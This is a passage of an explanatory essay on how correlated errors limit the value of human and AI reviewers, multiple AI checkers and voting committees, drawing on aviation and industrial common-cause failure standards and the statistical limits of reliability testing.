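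Reviewers also reject some correct work. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows how to account for this when a worker redoes or drops rejected answers. Review multiplies the odds that an answer is right by this ratio:

share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted

If a reviewer accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, her review multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 9.5, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 940 to 1. A more suspicious reviewer might accept 60% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. She multiplies the odds by 12, which is only slightly better, and sends back 40% of the right answers. A second reviewer multiplies the odds again, but only if he doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the first.

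### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

If two reviewers each miss a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is what chance would produce, and the second is the extra overlap. When the reviewers miss equally many errors, ρ is the same as κ from the first section. Suppose each misses 10%, and the pharmacy wants at most one prescription in 10,000 to go out wrong:

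| Correlation between reviewers (ρ) | Errors both miss | Highest acceptable error rate before review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.53% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two reviewers' errors nearly halves the acceptable error rate. Fingerprint examiners showed roughly that correlation when they wrongly excluded a match. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of the first reviewer's errors.

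As reviewers get better, shared blind spots account for a larger share of the errors they both miss. If two reviewers each miss 1% of errors and their misses are independent, they both miss one error in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.1, they both miss about 11.

The same formula applies when a second AI checks the first by doing the work again. If both have an error rate e, the second will also be wrong on this share of the first one's errors:

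e + ρ(1 − e)

Suppose one AI checks another's work, and each is wrong on 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, the second AI fails on 1% of the first one's errors. If the correlation is 0.5, it fails on 50.5% of them. Some of these shared failures will still be noticed because the two wrong answers differ. But a buyer who knows only that each model is right 99% of the time can't tell whether the check will catch almost every error or about half.

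### Why adding more checkers stops helping

An organisation might try to make up for correlated errors by adding more checkers. If it averages n estimates whose errors are equally large and equally correlated, the effective number of independent estimates is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number is 1 divided by the remaining error in the earlier formula for averaging economists' forecasts. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

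| Correlation | 2 estimates | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Economists' growth forecasts had a correlation of about 0.8, so forecasts from any number of such economists give at most as much information as forecasts from 1.25 independent ones.

The effective number describes averages, and votes need a different calculation. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each voter has a hidden score for every case. Part of the score is common to all voters and part is the voter's own, and the voter is wrong if the score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. Adding voters cancels out the individual parts but leaves the common part. With a very large number of voters, the majority is still wrong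 with probability:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

Here p is each voter's accuracy, r is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve is below x. The hidden scores are more strongly correlated than the errors, so the ρ used for the two reviewers can't replace r.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. For openly available models from different families, r averaged about 0.6. At that value, voters who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong together on 14% of cases, however many voted. The figure would be 0.13% for voters who are each right 99% of the time.

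This limit also determines how accurate each voter has to be. If an organisation can accept one wrong decision in 100,000 and r is 0.6, each voter can be wrong at most about once in 2,100 cases. If the voters' errors were independent, a large enough group could meet that target even if each voter were right only slightly more than half the time. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that, under these assumptions, no rule for combining the votes can reduce the error rate below this limit.

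The number of votes required for approval still matters, because accepting something bad may be much worse than rejecting something good. On Li and Hai's scale, the average loss was 60.25 when a simple majority decided. It fell to 52.50 when they set the required number of approvals according to how serious each kind of mistake was, and to 50.77 when they also took correlation into account. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the seriousness of mistakes, which an organisation can do without measuring correlations.

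### Many errors on the same day

Correlated errors can also matter when nobody checks the work, because many can happen at once. Suppose an AI handles 10,000 prescriptions a day for a group of hospitals and gets 0.1% of them wrong, an average of ten a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of more than 50 in a day is less than one in a billion billion. If they all come from one shared cause, 999 days out of 1,000 have no errors, and on the remaining day all 10,000 prescriptions are wrong.

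Suppose the hospitals can trace and treat up to 50 affected patients a day, and want to exceed that number on at most one day in a million. If errors are independent, the AI can get up to about 0.24% of prescriptions wrong. If errors are fully shared, the chance of exceeding 50 patients on a given day equals the error rate, so the error rate can be at most 0.0001%. That is a thousand times lower than the 0.1% that was easily good enough with independent errors.

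Most systems would have a mixture of the two. If β is the share of errors that come from a cause affecting every prescription that day, the chance of a disastrous day is roughly β times the error rate:

| Share of errors from the common cause (β) | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.001% |
| 100% | 0.0001% |

If 1% of the errors share a cause, the requirement becomes 24 times stricter. Errors by human staff can also share a cause, such as a misprint in a dosing guideline, so the hospitals would have to check for shared causes there too.

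Few faults affect every case, however. If the AI confused two rarely used drugs, it might get 30 prescriptions a day wrong, which the hospitals could manage. They could also limit the damage by giving a new version of the software only 50 prescriptions on its first day. That would protect them from a fault present from the start, but not from one that appears later, for example when a new drug comes onto the market.

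### When correlation makes no difference

If losses add up and there is no second check, correlation between errors doesn't change the average loss. Suppose an AI issues 10,000 parking permits a day for a city, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the city $30. The city loses $300 a day on average, whether the AI makes ten separate mistakes a day or gets every permit wrong on one day in 1,000. If the city can easily absorb a loss of $300,000 every three years or so, it has no financial reason to prefer independent errors.

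Correlation changes how much the daily total varies. For N cases with error rate e, the standard deviation of the number of errors is:

√(N × e × (1 − e) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

For the permits, the standard deviation of the daily error total is about 3 if the errors are independent, 32 if their correlation is 0.01, and 316 if they are fully shared. Even a correlation too small to notice in most tests can make the daily total vary ten times as much as it would with independent errors.

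That variation does harm when many errors at once are worse than the same number spread out. A hospital can treat ten overdoses a day but not 10,000 at once, and a small insurer might survive years of minor overpayments but not one huge loss. An organisation therefore needs to know whether its errors would do more harm if they happened together before it decides how much to spend on avoiding shared errors.

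### How aviation and industry allow for common causes

Engineers have faced the same problem with backup equipment for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. No single failure, however unlikely, may be capable of causing a catastrophe, which normally means the loss of the aircraft.

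Each type of catastrophic failure must also have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA traces this figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems. They then divided the resulting one in ten million among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure.

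The figure therefore depends on rough assumptions, and the FAA says meeting it isn't enough if experience indicates the failure can occur. Manufacturers also have to look for mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance that could disable a part and its backup together. Under this approach, two copies of a model that check each other would count as one part. If a mistake they both made could bring down an aircraft, a low error rate would not make the arrangement acceptable.

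The FAA also has a rule for hidden failures, which nobody notices when they happen. If a hidden failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe, the rate of the hidden failure multiplied by the time it can stay hidden should be no more than one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours. If a hospital applied the same limit to a model that developed a serious hidden fault about once in 1,000 days, it would have to test the model every day.

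The FAA sets no such figures for people, because it doesn't think it can feasibly calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, it requires manufacturers to verify that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. It's unclear which approach should apply to an AI that took over a pilot's task, since the AI would be equipment doing a job that the FAA has never held to a numerical error rate.

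Factories and oil platforms use an explicit allowance for common-mode failures, or common cause failures, as IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, calls them. To estimate how often they happen, engineers split a part's failure rate λ in two:

independent failures = (1 − β)λ

common-cause failures = βλ

Suppose two gas detectors each fail to respond to 1% of leaks. If their failures were independent, both would miss one leak in 10,000. If instead 10% of each detector's failures came from a common cause that made both fail, both would miss about 11 in 10,000. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) uses this 10% share, called β, in an example with pressure transmitters. Nearly all of the 11 misses come from the common cause, so making the detectors more different would help more than adding a third one of the same kind.

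The safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β, such as whether the cables for each channel run separately and whether the designers of different channels worked without communicating. In *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024) object that the standard doesn't explain the basis for each answer's score. They propose 33 more questions, mostly about human factors and programmable controllers.

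Actual failures suggest that engineers have often assumed too low a β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended β values between 11% and 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier handbook. For gas detectors, the value rose from 7% to 15%, which would double the calculated chance that both detectors in the example miss a leak. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment and others had many, so an average β could be badly wrong for a particular site.

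An organisation that wants one model to check another has an advantage over these engineers, because it can give both models thousands of cases with known answers and count the errors they share. The cases should come from its own kind of work, because two models might make the same mistakes in reading contracts but different ones in reading X-rays.

### What testing can prove

A test can show that an error rate is probably below some limit, but not that it is zero. If a system has an error rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n:

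| What the tester wants to show | Test needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| At most 0.2% of prescriptions are wrong | 1,500 prescriptions |
| At most 0.01% are wrong | 30,000 prescriptions |
| At most one day in a million is disastrous | 3 million days |

The last row shows why testing can't solve the problem of shared errors. Three million days of testing would take more than 8,000 years, and processing more prescriptions each day wouldn't shorten that time if the cause affects a whole day's work. The hospitals would need other protection, such as limiting how many patients a single fault can reach.

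A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. An AI with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 22% chance of getting all 1,500 prescriptions right, even though that rate is half the limit. Testers can allow for this by using a larger sample. If they find one error, the limit becomes about 4.7/n, and if they find two, about 6.3/n.

These figures also assume that the test cases are representative of the real work. If 1% of the 30,000 prescriptions are for infants, a perfect result on those 300 shows only that the error rate for infants is probably below 1%. Asking a model about the same prescription 1,000 times doesn't provide 1,000 separate tests, because the model may make the same error every time.

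It is hard to say what counts as a representative case for an AI agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter web pages, software tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of tasks to sample from. An agent's surroundings also change over time. A pharmacy that gives an AI one narrow task can therefore learn much more from a test than a company that lets an agent handle whatever its customers ask for.

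The tests needed to demonstrate the reliability that aviation demands would take too long to run. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system that should fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

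Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because the testers would have to show that the programs don't fail together. Butler and Finelli describe separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they failed together a thousand times that often, 100 years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The testers might then wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

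Few employers have tested people this thoroughly either. A radiologist who reads 3,000 mammograms a year would have to go a year without a mistake to show that her error rate is probably below 0.1%, and someone would have to know the right answer for every mammogram. An AI could read the same number much faster, but the result would apply only to the version tested. An update can introduce new faults, as Waymo's did.

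### If AI errors are easier to catch

Some of these results reverse if reviewers catch a larger share of AI errors than of human ones. Suppose they miss 50% of the staff's errors and only 10% of the AI's. If the staff get 1% of prescriptions wrong, the AI could get up to 5% wrong without more errors getting past review. Reviewers could catch a larger share of the AI's errors when those errors are easy to look up, such as invented court cases.

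The AI would still create more work. Out of 10,000 prescriptions, the staff would get 100 wrong and reviewers would correct 50. The AI would get 500 wrong and reviewers would correct 450. Patients would receive 50 wrong prescriptions either way, but the pharmacy would have to make nine times as many corrections, which might cost more than the AI saves.

Shared errors can even become an advantage if reviewers notice them. In the example with 10,000 prescriptions a day, suppose a shared fault makes every prescription wrong on one day in 1,000. Reviewers check each prescription before it reaches a patient and stop the AI as soon as they notice an error. If they have a 13% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance that more than 50 wrong prescriptions reach patients that day is less than one in 1,000. Such a day comes only once in 1,000 days, so the hospitals meet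 their limit of one day in a million with an error rate of 0.1%, a thousand times higher than they could accept without review.

Reviewers have no such advantage when errors are independent, because stopping the AI after one error doesn't remove a cause of the others. A reviewer who misses 87% of errors would miss about nine of the ten that occur each day.

Repeated errors are an advantage only if reviewers have a fresh chance to notice each one. If they don't know that a dose is wrong, seeing it again won't help, and they will approve all 10,000 wrong prescriptions.
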